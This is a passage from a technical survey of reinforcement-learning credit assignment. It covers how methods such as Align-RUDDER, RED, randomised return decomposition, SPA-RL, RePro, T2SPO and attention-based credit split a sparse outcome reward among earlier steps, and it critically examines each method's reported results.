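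The method first turns each demonstration into a string of events, such as gaining an item, by clustering the changes between consecutive states. It works best with about 20 kinds of event. An alignment program then lines up the strings so that matching events fall into the same columns. A match on event i scores 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the event's frequency in the demonstrations, so rare events count for more. Mismatches usually receive a small penalty. The aligned strings yield a profile, a table of how well each event fits each position. To assign credit in a new episode, the method scores each prefix of the episode's event string against the profile and rewards each step with the difference between successive scores, scaled to the size of the return. As in RUDDER, a final correction makes the rewards sum exactly to the return.

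Patil and colleagues tested the credit directly in a one-dimensional world where an agent must collect a key and open a chest. The important steps are known in advance, and a method counts as detecting one if it gives that step more than the episode's average reward. With two, five or ten training episodes, alignment detected 96% of the important steps on average and the LSTM detected 46%. This is better evidence about credit than a game score, although the task is tiny and the threshold is low.

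With ten or fewer demonstrations, Align-RUDDER learned faster than four other methods, including the original RUDDER, in two grid worlds with four and eight rooms. Patil and colleagues also tested it on mining a diamond in Minecraft, with a reward only for the diamond. They aligned the ten shortest successful human demonstrations and used the steps with high credit to divide the task into 31 subtasks, each with its own agent. The agents obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. Since all 31 subtasks had to succeed in a row, this corresponds to an average success rate of about 80% per subtask. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method that learned its own subgoals had mined a diamond.

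The profile measures how closely an agent follows the demonstrators. An event that every demonstrator went through out of habit could therefore earn credit even if it did not help. The method also assumes that the demonstrators shared a strategy. If they did not, the alignment may find no common events, and the correction then gives the whole reward at the end, as before.

### RED: a reward model as the predictor

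RUDDER trains its predictor from scratch. Developers who train language models on human preferences already have a network that might do the same job. Their reward model reads a prompt and a complete response, and gives the response a score that reflects how much people would like it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply this model to every prefix of the response. If R(x, y≤t) is its score for prompt x and the first t tokens of response y, token t earns

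rₜ = R(x, y≤t) − R(x, y≤t−1).

In one example of RED, a model answers "Yes" to the question of whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, then restates the fact in a full sentence. Ordinary training assigns the response's whole score of 0.8 to the last token, while RED gives the largest share to "Yes". RED needs no extra training because the reward model already computes an internal state at every token.

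RED's rewards add up to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone, so the best response stays the best, as with potential-based shaping. RED's credit is optimal in RUDDER's sense only if the score of a partial response equals the average score of the complete responses that might follow from it. This may not hold, because reward models learn from comparisons of complete responses.

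Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on Nectar, a set of questions with ranked answers. The reward model's average score rose from 1.46 to 3.48 for LLaMA-7B, from 3.97 to 5.63 for LLaMA3-8B and from 4.16 to 4.50 for Qwen2.5-7B. When GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, only LLaMA-7B showed a clear gain, with wins minus losses rising from 2 to 39 percentage points. This margin barely changed for LLaMA3-8B, from 12.5 to 13, and fell from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen2.5-7B, because RED increased losses as well as wins. On a task that balanced helpfulness against harm, RED usually improved the scores, but in one configuration the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%.

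To show that the credit needn't be accurate, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward and subtracted the total from the last token's reward. RED still beat training with a single final reward. This test is weaker than it seems, because RED's rewards from token t onwards add up to the final score minus the score of the text before t. That earlier score is a baseline, so it doesn't change the average update, and neither does the noise added to earlier tokens. RED's gains must therefore come from less noisy updates, or from PPO's usual advantage estimator, which gives nearby rewards more weight than distant ones. Neither explanation requires the credit to match what each token caused. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that RED cannot accurately reward whole reasoning steps, which makes it hard to improve mathematics or coding without specialised data.

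## Fitting step rewards that add up to the episode's return

RUDDER gets its step rewards by subtracting one prediction of the return from the next. A trainer can also fit the step rewards directly. A network takes a single state and action and outputs a reward r̂(s, a). Training adjusts it until its rewards over each finished episode add up to that episode's return.

This is ordinary least-squares regression. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the loss is

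L(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − Σₜ r̂_θ(sₜ, aₜ))² ],

averaged over the stored episodes τ. It assumes that the return is at least roughly a sum of hidden rewards, each of which depends on one state and action. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give the distance a robot runs and the number of products a factory makes as examples.

Even if the fit recovers the hidden rewards exactly, those rewards don't measure what each action caused. Suppose a robot is rewarded for the distance it covers, and it crouches before a leap. It covers no ground while crouching, so the crouch gets no reward and the leap gets all of it. The learning algorithm still has to discover that crouching leads to later reward. An optimal redistribution in RUDDER's sense would reward the crouch immediately.

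### Many splits fit equally well

Suppose the coding agent always runs the tests straight after a repair and never at any other time. Every episode with both steps succeeds, and every episode with neither fails. If all other steps get zero, a perfect fit requires only that

r̂(repair) + r̂(test run) = 1.

The rewards for the repair and the test run could be 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4, since each pair adds up to the return of 1. More episodes with the same two steps and the same return would not narrow the choice. But one episode in which the agent repairs the code, skips the test run and still passes would settle it, because the reward would then have to be 1 for the repair and 0 for the test run.

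The choice of step rewards matters as soon as the policy changes. With rewards of 5 and −4, an agent that skips the test run collects 5 instead of 1, although the outcome is the same. Theorem 1 requires the step rewards to add up to the return in every possible episode, but a perfect fit guarantees this only for the episodes in the data.

Explaining away can happen here, as in RUDDER. If a coding agent's last state and action determine the result, assigning the full outcome to the last turn and zero to every other turn fits the return as well as the optimal rewards do. This problem is largely absent in simulated robot tasks because a robot's final posture doesn't reveal how far it ran earlier.

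Ren and colleagues call the regression ill-posed because each return has to determine the rewards of up to 1,000 steps. They warn that some solutions minimise the loss but do little to guide the policy.

### IRCR: equal shares, averaged over episodes

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, replaced the regression with averaging. Their method, IRCR (iterative relative credit refinement), divides each episode's return equally among its steps, then averages the shares that each state-action pair receives over all the episodes that contain it. Apart from a constant factor, the reward for taking action a in state s is therefore the average return of the episodes in which the agent did so.

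Averaging over episodes distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Episodes with the bad edit succeed 30% of the time and those with the good edit 90%, so the edits earn 0.3 and 0.9. When the only reward comes at the end and the episodes come from the current policy, these averages estimate Q(s, a).

However, IRCR gives this whole amount as the reward at every step, not just the change in it. The four turns of the coding episode would get 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 2.8, or 0.7 after dividing by the number of turns, while the actual return was 1. If all episodes have the same length, the average total of the divided rewards is correct for the policy that produced the data, but it may be too high or too low for other policies. IRCR therefore lacks the guarantee of Theorem 1.

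In continuous tasks an agent almost never repeats the same state and action, so IRCR labels each stored step with the return of its own episode, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and relies on the value network to average over similar steps. Gangwani and colleagues tested this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to run, hop or balance. They withheld the usual step rewards and gave the agent their sum at the end of each episode. The standard algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) learned nothing useful from this delayed reward. With IRCR's rewards, SAC learned faster than every other method tested, including one that fitted the return with a Transformer. They had no data for the Transformer on three of the tasks.

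### Randomised return decomposition

The least-squares loss requires the network to evaluate every step of an episode before it can compare the sum with the return. Ren and colleagues evaluate only K randomly chosen steps out of T and scale up their sum:

L_rand(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − (T/K) Σ r̂_θ(sₜ, aₜ))² ],

where the sum now runs over the random subset. The scaled sum is correct on average, but it varies with the subset, and squaring turns this variation into an extra term:

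L_rand = L + E[ T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) ].

Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within an episode. The extra term penalises uneven rewards, so it favours the perfect fits whose rewards vary least. The penalties for the four-turn coding episode with K = 2 are as follows.

| Split of the outcome | Rewards for the four turns | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
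| Differences of action values | 0.6, −0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Everything on the last turn | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |

The penalty discourages the late reward, but it is also lower for an equal split than for the optimal one. For the repair and the test run, it is lowest at 0.5 each, whichever of them mattered. The network can't split every return equally, because the same step may occur in both successful and failed episodes, and its reward has to fit both.

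K sets the strength of the penalty. If K = T, the penalty disappears, leaving the ordinary regression. If K = 1 and all episodes have the same length, the best solution is IRCR's average divided by T. Ren and colleagues used K = 64 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which gives the penalty about 1.5% of the weight it has at K = 1.

Across 30 runs of each MuJoCo task, randomised decomposition generally learned faster and reached better policies than IRCR and RUDDER. A version that subtracts an estimate of the penalty from the loss did worse in most tasks. So a preference for even rewards helped training, though the penalty doesn't depend on what the steps caused. Larger subsets were usually somewhat better, but the largest had a clear benefit only in HalfCheetah, which has the longest episodes on average. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit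 Multimodal Feedback* (2024) later applied the same loss to conversational agents.

### Diaster: cutting the episode in two

A sum of separate step rewards cannot represent cases where two steps matter only in combination. In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore score whole stretches of an episode with a recurrent network. Their method, Diaster, cuts each episode at a random point and trains the network so that the scores of the two parts add up to the return. A step's credit is the score of the episode through that step minus the score through the previous step. A second network learns the average of these differences for each state and action, and the agent trains on its output.

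The differences add up to the score of the whole episode, as in RUDDER. Lin and colleagues prove that the averaged rewards preserve the expected return of the policy that generated the episodes, to the extent that the scores fit. They argue that credit is easier to assign between two parts than among a thousand steps, and that the many possible ways to cut an episode provide more training examples.

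The cuts do not remove the ambiguity, however. If step rewards fit the returns perfectly and each part's score is the sum of its step rewards, the two scores add up to the return wherever the cut falls. The repair and the test run can therefore still divide their reward of 1 in any proportion.

Diaster learned faster than RUDDER in all seven MuJoCo tasks. It also learned faster than IRCR and randomised decomposition in most of them, but was slightly worse than both in HumanoidStandup. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, the network only predicts the return, and with a cut after every step, the method becomes the ordinary regression. Both extremes performed poorly, and one or five cuts worked best. Training directly on the differences, without the second network, hurt performance in all four tasks they tried.

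### Synthetic Returns: explaining a reward by earlier states

An episode may contain many rewards, most of which have nothing to do with the action in question. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, fit each reward separately instead of the total:

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) Σₖ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ), with the sum over all steps k before t.

Here b(sₜ) is the part of the reward that the current state predicts, and c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g(sₜ), a number between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier contributions count at step t. Once the network has learned c, the agent receives c(s) as a bonus when it enters state s, long before the reward that c(s) predicts.

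In one test, the agent could pick up a key before spending 60 steps in a room with apples worth 1 each. It then reached a door worth 5 that opened only with the key. An ordinary agent learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key reliably. With synthetic returns, the agent learned both, and the bonus rose sharply when it picked up the key and stayed near zero among the apples. In the Atari game Skiing, where penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end, the method reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the earlier Agent57. Both figures come from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report large differences between runs.

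They also acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, the method doesn't determine which one gets the credit. This is the same ambiguity as with the repair and the test run. The bonuses are not potential differences either, so they can change which policy is best. In Skiing, the agent trained on the bonuses without the game's own rewards.

### LaRe: a language model chooses what to measure

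Qu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Latent Reward* (2024), describe how co-occurring events can mislead a policy. In their example, an agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door, and a light switch is closer. Early in training, the agent often turns on the light before finding the button, so many successful episodes include the light, and the fitted rewards encourage the agent to turn it on.

Generative return decomposition, which Zhang, Du and colleagues introduced in 2023 (this is not the Zhang of the 2026 survey), addresses the problem by learning a causal graph of which parts of the state affect the reward and filtering out the rest. But the graph still depends on how varied the episodes are. If the light were on in every success and off in every failure, the returns alone could not rule it out as a cause of the reward.

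Qu and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge instead. Their method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each variable in the state. GPT-4o then writes a program φ(s, a) that computes several measures of performance. For HumanoidStandup, in which a simulated body has to get up from the floor, one program computed six measures, including torso height, speed of movement and the force applied at the joints. A small network f turns the measures into a reward, and the trainer fits it with the usual loss:

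L = E[ (R(τ) − Σₜ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))² ].

The network f now receives about five inputs per step, compared with 376 state variables in HumanoidStandup.

To reduce errors, GPT-4o first writes five candidate programs and then combines them into a better one. LaRe runs the result on randomly collected states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the program works. Without this check, the programs ran in 0% to 40% of cases, depending on the task.

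The check tests only whether the code runs, so a flawed measure can pass it. In the HumanoidStandup program, "orientation stability" is 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of the four numbers that describe the torso's orientation. One of these numbers is 1 when the body is upright, and a different one is 1 when it is upside down. The others are 0, so the measure is 0 in both positions. The network f can give such a measure little weight, but it can't recover information that the program leaves out. The paper's proof that LaRe learns faster assumes that the measures contain everything the true reward depends on.

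Qu and colleagues compared the fitted rewards directly with the step rewards they had withheld. In HalfCheetah, the average error was 0.7 for LaRe, 9.6 for ordinary regression and 10.7 for randomised decomposition without its variance penalty. In Reacher, the corresponding errors were 0.0002, 0.004 and 0.011. The HalfCheetah returns were at most about 10,000 over 1,000 steps, or 10 per step, so the older methods' errors were about as large as the rewards. This is good evidence that LaRe recovers withheld rewards more accurately than the older methods, but it covers only two tasks, and a step's reward is not the same as its causal credit.

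LaRe also learned faster than the older decomposition methods in all four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. To check that GPT-4o was not just recalling familiar benchmarks, the researchers invented a task in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe again beat the older methods and did nearly as well as training on the true step rewards.

In some tasks LaRe even outperformed agents trained on the true rewards. Qu and colleagues suggest that in HumanoidStandup, the measures of stability helped because the true reward doesn't include stability. But they scored all the agents by the true reward, so rewarding stability could help only by making that reward easier to earn, perhaps because a steady body gets up sooner. Since no estimate can match the true rewards better than the true rewards themselves, LaRe's better results in these tasks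 must have another cause, and better training results are therefore weak evidence of more accurate credit.

These MuJoCo experiments suit the regression unusually well because the researchers created each return by adding up step rewards, whereas a coding agent's pass or fail is not such a sum. The test most like pass or fail gave HalfCheetah a single reward of 1 if it had run more than 500 units of distance by the end. LaRe still outperformed the older methods, but the researchers ran this test on only one task. LaRe also needs a state made of variables with known meanings, which a coding agent's transcript does not provide. Progress estimators for language agents work from the transcript.

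## Progress estimators for language agents

A language model can read an agent's transcript directly, so researchers have trained language models to estimate how much each turn advances a task.

### SPA-RL

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) redistributes sparse rewards to the earlier actions of language agents that buy products in a simulated online shop (WebShop) or do household tasks through text commands (ALFWorld and VirtualHome). SPA stands for stepwise progress attribution.

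A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, first learns to imitate successful expert episodes. It then attempts every training task ten times, with enough randomness to produce varied episodes. The resulting dataset pairs each episode with its final reward and contains about 28,500 episodes for ALFWorld.

The progress estimator is another language model with a small network attached to its last hidden layer, the internal numbers from which it would normally choose the next token. For each turn, it reads the task, the history and the new action, and outputs a contribution ĉₜ. Training minimises

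(Σₜ ĉₜ − R)²,

averaged over the stored episodes.

SPA-RL's network outputs the contributions directly, although Zhang's survey describes the method as taking differences between successive progress scores, as RUDDER does with its predictions. An appendix to the SPA-RL paper rewrites each contribution as a difference between two potentials, but any list of numbers can be written as the differences of its running total. In SPA-RL, that running total is not trained to predict the outcome partway through an episode. The method is therefore the least-squares fit of the previous section with a language model as the network, and it has the same ambiguity about how to split the outcome.

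During reinforcement learning, each turn also earns a "grounding signal" gₜ, which is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 if not:

rₜ = ĉₜ + 0.5 gₜ.

PPO computes its advantages from these rewards instead of the final reward, and updates the agent in one pass over the data.

According to the appendix, the contributions leave the policy gradient unchanged. This holds without discounting if the contributions add up to the exact outcome in every episode. But the grounding signal is an uncorrected per-step bonus, so a long failure can receive more reward than a quick success. The agents still learned to succeed more often, perhaps because training was too short for them to exploit the bonus.

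On 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the success rates correspond to the following numbers of tasks.

| Training method | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the final reward | 73.9% | 99 |
| Best earlier methods | 75.4% | 101 |
| Contributions only | 77.6% | 104 |
| Grounding signal only | 77.6% | 104 |
| SPA-RL (both) | 79.1% | 106 |

Rewarding executable actions helped as much as estimating progress, and the full method solved only two more tasks than either part alone. SPA-RL reached 64.1% on WebShop, 1.1 points (about two of 200 tasks) ahead of the next-best method, and 53.4% on VirtualHome, 1.3 points (about three of 247 tasks) ahead.

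Experiments with different step rewards on ALFWorld give better evidence that the shares contain useful information. When Wang and colleagues replaced the shares with an equal split of the outcome or with random numbers, the agent did no better than with ordinary PPO. SPA-RL also outperformed training with rewards estimated by running episodes on from each step. Those estimates are closer to the definition of faithful credit, so SPA-RL's better training results don't show that its credit was more accurate.

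### RePro: judging progress again after the result

An agent can also estimate its own progress. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first asked agents for an estimate before each action. On WebShop, this reduced DeepSeek's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. The rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt included examples of finished episodes that the same model had annotated with progress estimates after seeing their results. Examples with random progress numbers gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so part of the gain came from seeing the episodes.

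Their training method, RePro, has the agent state its progress as a percentage at each turn. After the episode, the agent rereads the transcript, now knowing the result, and estimates the progress pₜ before each action again. Each turn except the last then earns

β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ),

where β sets the size of the reward. These terms add up to β times the difference between the last estimate and the first. Unlike SPA-RL, RePro keeps the environment's own reward and adds the progress rewards to it. Smaller rewards encourage the agent's estimates during the episode to match its later ones. Before reinforcement learning, the agent learns the format from reflections that DeepSeek-V4 wrote about successful episodes.

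The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but its potential depends on how the episode ended. Suppose the agent rates the state before the repair at 80% because its estimate takes into account that the repair later worked. The repair can then add at most 20 points of progress, even though the episode would have failed without it. The agent also produces the estimates that determine its own reward, and the shaping theorem doesn't cover that case.

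RePro nevertheless raised the WebShop success rate, averaged over the later part of training, from 67% to 76% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 68% to 80% for one with 3 billion, and from 75% to 80% for one with 7 billion. The comparison agents also stated their progress but earned no reward for it. Some of the improvement came from the DeepSeek examples, but with those examples and no retrospective rewards, the best success rates were still 5 to 7 points below RePro's. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model did just as well with only a penalty for badly formatted progress estimates.

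### T2SPO: counting the turns left

A successful episode shows how many turns were left at every state along the way. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *T2SPO*, use these counts as labels. A frozen encoder turns each past state into a list of numbers. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of examples, then receives 256 labelled states and predicts the remaining distance d̂ for a new one. The trainer updates the examples as the agent completes more episodes, but never retrains TabPFN. A turn's raw credit is the fall in predicted distance:

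Fₜ = d̂ₜ − d̂ₜ₊₁.

If the predictor expects three remaining turns at the start of the coding episode, then two, three, one and zero after each successive turn, the four turns earn +1, −1, +2 and +1. These credits add up to the three turns predicted at the start, not to the outcome reward. The trainer then compresses and rescales the credits, limits their size, and adds them to GRPO's advantages with a weight of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes void the guarantee of potential-based shaping. However, the credits let the agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails, which GRPO alone cannot do.

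The labels can also make a detour look like progress. In every stored success, the count of turns left falls by one at each turn, including the turn with the bad edit. The predictions can show that edit as a setback only if other episodes contain similar states without the edit and with fewer turns left. With 256 examples, predictions for WebShop states from successful episodes were off by 0.82 turns on average. The true distance changes by one per turn, so the errors are nearly as large as the changes the method is meant to measure, although errors in neighbouring states may partly cancel.

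With T2SPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 73.7% of WebShop tasks, against 56.8% with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 75.8%, against 66.1%. The gains on ALFWorld were 1.9 and 6.0 points, but results varied so much between runs that these could easily be due to chance. GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, did better than T2SPO on ALFWorld at both sizes. The researchers took all the baseline results from an earlier paper. T2SPO also started with 128 stored episodes from an already trained agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its credit assignment.

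### Implicit process rewards

Two language models can supply step credit without a network that outputs scores. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Suppose a trainer models the outcome of an episode τ as the log-probability ratio of a trained model π and a reference model π_ref. Then

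β log [π(τ) / π_ref(τ)] = Σₜ β log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)],

where β is a positive constant. The environment's replies don't come from either model, so their probabilities cancel. The terms of the tokens in a turn add up to the turn's credit.

Fitting π requires only outcome labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that step scores obtained this way beat a baseline trained on automatically generated step labels for mathematics problems, using less than 1/38 of the data. Adding step labels to the training did not improve results further.

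The split into turns is exact for any two models, even untrained ones, so its exactness is no evidence that the shares are right. But the ratio does restrict the possible splits. Each model's probabilities must sum to one in every state, so π can make some actions more likely than the reference model does only by making others less likely. For example, the agent from the previous section always runs the tests after a repair. If the reference model gives that test run a probability of 1, π cannot give it a higher one, so the positive credit must go to the repair instead of the test run.

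*TreeBoN* (2024) restates a result by Rafailov and colleagues that each term equals the change in π's value if the environment is deterministic and π is the optimal policy for the reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. If the reference model has the same chances of success as the coding agent and β is 1, the value when the chance of success is p is log(1 − p + pe). The four turns then get +0.19, −0.29, +0.52 and +0.07, close to the changes in the original agent's value. With β = 0.1, the penalty is small enough that the optimal policy repairs the bad edit almost every time, so the edit lowers the value by only 0.07.

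Researchers have applied the same formula to agents. *AgentRM* (2025) fits the ratio to the environment's final score on 16 attempts per task. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) presents iStar, which alternates between training the agent and training a model that scores the agent's steps. The scoring model learns from pairs of better and worse episodes. iStar reached 86.5% success on WebShop and 91.7% on a visual version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

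### Progress advantage

Many developers already have two suitable models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, calculates the ratio from these models without further training and calls it the progress advantage.

The tool results and user messages an agent receives may be random, in which case the ratio no longer matches the change in value. Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio still equals the optimal policy's advantage. The terms no longer have to add up to the outcome because they leave out luck, such as a random crash of the test server.

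They used the scores to choose the best of eight attempts on four benchmarks. Average success rose from 33.1% for a random choice to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. A perfect choice would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%, respectively. The scores also helped predict whether customer-service agents would succeed. The scores generally did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on the airline tasks, but Sonnet did much better for three of the four agents on the retail tasks.

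These results don't test the theorem closely. The theorem is about sums of token terms, but the researchers chose how to combine the terms for each application. To choose among attempts, they averaged the terms within each step and scored each attempt by its worst step. A fixed way of combining the terms also beat the baselines, so the gains don't depend entirely on this choice.

The theorem also requires an optimal policy and the right reference model, but developers rarely publish every intermediate model. In a Sokoban experiment with the true reference available, the score picked a successful attempt out of 128 for every test puzzle. When the public base model was used as the reference instead, the score beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can readily check whether a public model is close to optimal. Even for an optimal model, the ratio measures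 progress towards whatever the model's training rewarded, which may differ from the current task.

### Detours and exploration

A progress estimator has to lower its estimate when an agent makes a mistake and raise it when the agent recovers. Suppose the stored episodes contain a bad edit only when the agent later repairs it, and the two turns should receive +0.3 in total. SPA-RL could assign −0.3 to the edit and +0.6 to the repair, or 0 and +0.3, or +0.15 to each. All three give the correct sum, but the last rewards the agent for breaking the code. An episode in which the agent never repairs the edit would help the estimator distinguish between these options. However, the estimator learns from attempts the agent made before reinforcement learning, and these may not include the mistakes the agent makes later.

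RePro's progress estimates rarely fall during successful episodes. Ma and colleagues report decline rates of 0.02% to 1.28% in successful WebShop episodes, compared with 2.88% to 30.58% in failed ones. Successful shopping may involve few real setbacks, or an agent that knows it succeeded may describe its detours as steady progress. The data can't distinguish these explanations because, as the researchers note, progress in these tasks has no objective ground truth. Replaying episodes from the states before and after an apparent detour could provide a check.

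T2SPO has particular trouble with dead ends. Its main version learns only from successes, so it has no examples of a Sokoban box stuck in a corner, where no further moves will help. Learning only from successes also makes risky states look good. If an action succeeds immediately 10% of the time and otherwise ruins the task, every stored example of the state before that action shows one turn remaining. Adding failed episodes, labelled with the maximum episode length, raised ALFWorld success from 83.6% to 89.3% for the larger model but lowered WebShop success from 73.7% to 68.2% for the smaller one. This labelling also marks the good early turns of a failed episode as far from success.

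Exploration is difficult to credit because an agent can learn something useful without completing any of the task. If the coding agent reads an error log, the code is no closer to being fixed, but the agent's chance of fixing it may rise considerably. An estimator of the chance of success should reward that turn, while an estimator of the share of the task completed may not. T2SPO's ALFWorld version gives no progress credit to turns that leave the observation unchanged, and SPA-RL's grounding signal rewards every executable action, whether or not the agent learns anything from it.

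## Attention weights as shares of the reward

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, read a sequence with an operation called attention. At each position, attention gives every item read so far a weight and takes a weighted average of their contents. The weight of item i is

αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

where q is a list of d numbers computed from the current position and kᵢ is a list of the same length computed from item i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. *Decision Transformer* (2021) suggests that this matching already amounts to an implicit form of credit assignment.

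Other methods make the credit explicit. They take a network that predicts the return of an episode, or scores a response, and look up the weights behind its final output. Step i then receives

hᵢ = αᵢ R.

Suppose a return predictor attends to the four turns of the coding episode with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Since R = 1, these weights are also the turns' credits.

| Turn | Credit from attention | Reward from this turn on | Change in value |
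|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Makes a bad edit | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Repairs the edit | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Submits | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

The repair gets the largest share, but the bad edit also gets a reward because no weight can be negative. The credits add up to the outcome, so the best policy doesn't change. Each weight depends on the whole transcript, including later steps, so the credits are not causal. A trainer that uses the reward-to-go would credit the submission with only 0.1 of the outcome, even though the submission could still have ruined that outcome.

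### Temporal Value Transport

An early method used attention to send predicted value back to earlier steps. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, gave an agent an external memory that stores a summary of every step. The agent retrieves memories by attention when it predicts its return or chooses an action. If the retrieval at step t′ is strong enough, Temporal Value Transport (TVT) adds a bonus to the reward at each earlier step t:

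bonus = λ · w(t′, t) · V̂(t′ + 1).

Here w(t′, t) is the attention weight on step t, V̂ is the predicted return just after the retrieval, and λ is a discount, set to 0.9 in one experiment. Suppose an agent at a locked door predicts a return of 10 and places half its attention weight on the step when it picked up the key. With λ = 0.9, the reward for that step increases by 4.5. Steps fewer than 1/(1 − γ) steps before the retrieval get no bonus, since ordinary discounted returns already give them credit.

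In one test, the agent had to find a coloured square in a two-room maze, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then pick out the matching square for a final reward. When apples were worth five points each, the variation in apple rewards obscured the final reward. Of the agents tested, only the one with TVT learned to look for the square, and it did so even when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds.

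TVT can also handle bad outcomes, because the predicted value can be negative even though the weights cannot. In another test, the agent learned to limit its loss when picking up a red key led to a final reward of −1, a blue key to −10, and no key to −20.

But TVT copies value instead of moving it, so episode totals change and Theorem 1 does not apply. Hung and colleagues call the algorithm heuristic. After training, the agent predicted higher returns early in the maze task than it received. On many tasks without long delays, the agent performed about as well with TVT as without it, and on one it performed slightly worse with TVT.

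### SECRET

*Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, 2020) moved the attention into a separate network. Its method, SECRET, trains a Transformer with a single attention layer on stored episodes. The network predicts whether the reward at each step is positive, negative or zero. When it correctly predicts a nonzero reward, its attention weights divide that reward among the steps up to that point.

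SECRET then gives each state a potential based on the average credit, across stored episodes, of the actions that led into it. Because this potential depends only on the state, shaping the reward with it leaves the best policy unchanged.

A full picture of a gridworld shows which switches the agent has already activated, so the network can predict the reward from the current picture without using earlier steps. Ferret and colleagues cropped each picture to the nine squares around the agent to prevent this explaining away.

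The credit was tested in a gridworld called Triggers, where a prize is worth +1 if the agent has activated every switch and −1 otherwise, so the experimenters knew which earlier steps mattered. A step counted as credited if its weight exceeded 0.2. On average, 96% of the credited steps activated a switch, and the method credited 94% of the steps that activated one. This is unusually direct evidence for an attention method, but the cropping had removed the misleading clues, and the test counted walking towards a switch as irrelevant.

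SECRET's extra rewards also helped agents learn faster in larger grids and in grids with reversed controls. With reversed controls, reusing the old agent's network could instead slow learning down.

### Attention Based Credit

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied attention weights to the training of language models. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), uses the reward model, which gives each complete response a score r. ABC takes the weights from the model's last attention layer at the point where it computes the score. It averages them over the layer's heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. Token t earns

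β αₜ r,

and the last token earns an additional (1 − β) r. With r = 2 and β = 0.5, a token with weight 0.3 earns 0.3, and the last token earns 1 on top of its own share. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the method costs almost nothing.

ABC preserves the optimal policy because the rewards for each response add up to r, so Theorem 1 applies. Chan and colleagues instead argue that the running total of the credits, r(α₁ + … + αₜ), is a potential. However, a potential must depend only on the current state, while r and the weights depend on tokens the model has yet to write. The paper defines r and the weights by the completion that the current policy would produce, so the running total for a given prefix changes during training, and under random sampling the same prefix can lead to different scores. The running total also ends at r instead of zero.

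β also affects learning. With β = 1, tokens near the end have little reward still to come, while with β = 0.5 every token has at least half the score still to come.

The researchers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to answer users. They compared ABC with giving the whole reward at the end and with splitting it equally among all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

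| Task | ABC | Final reward only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

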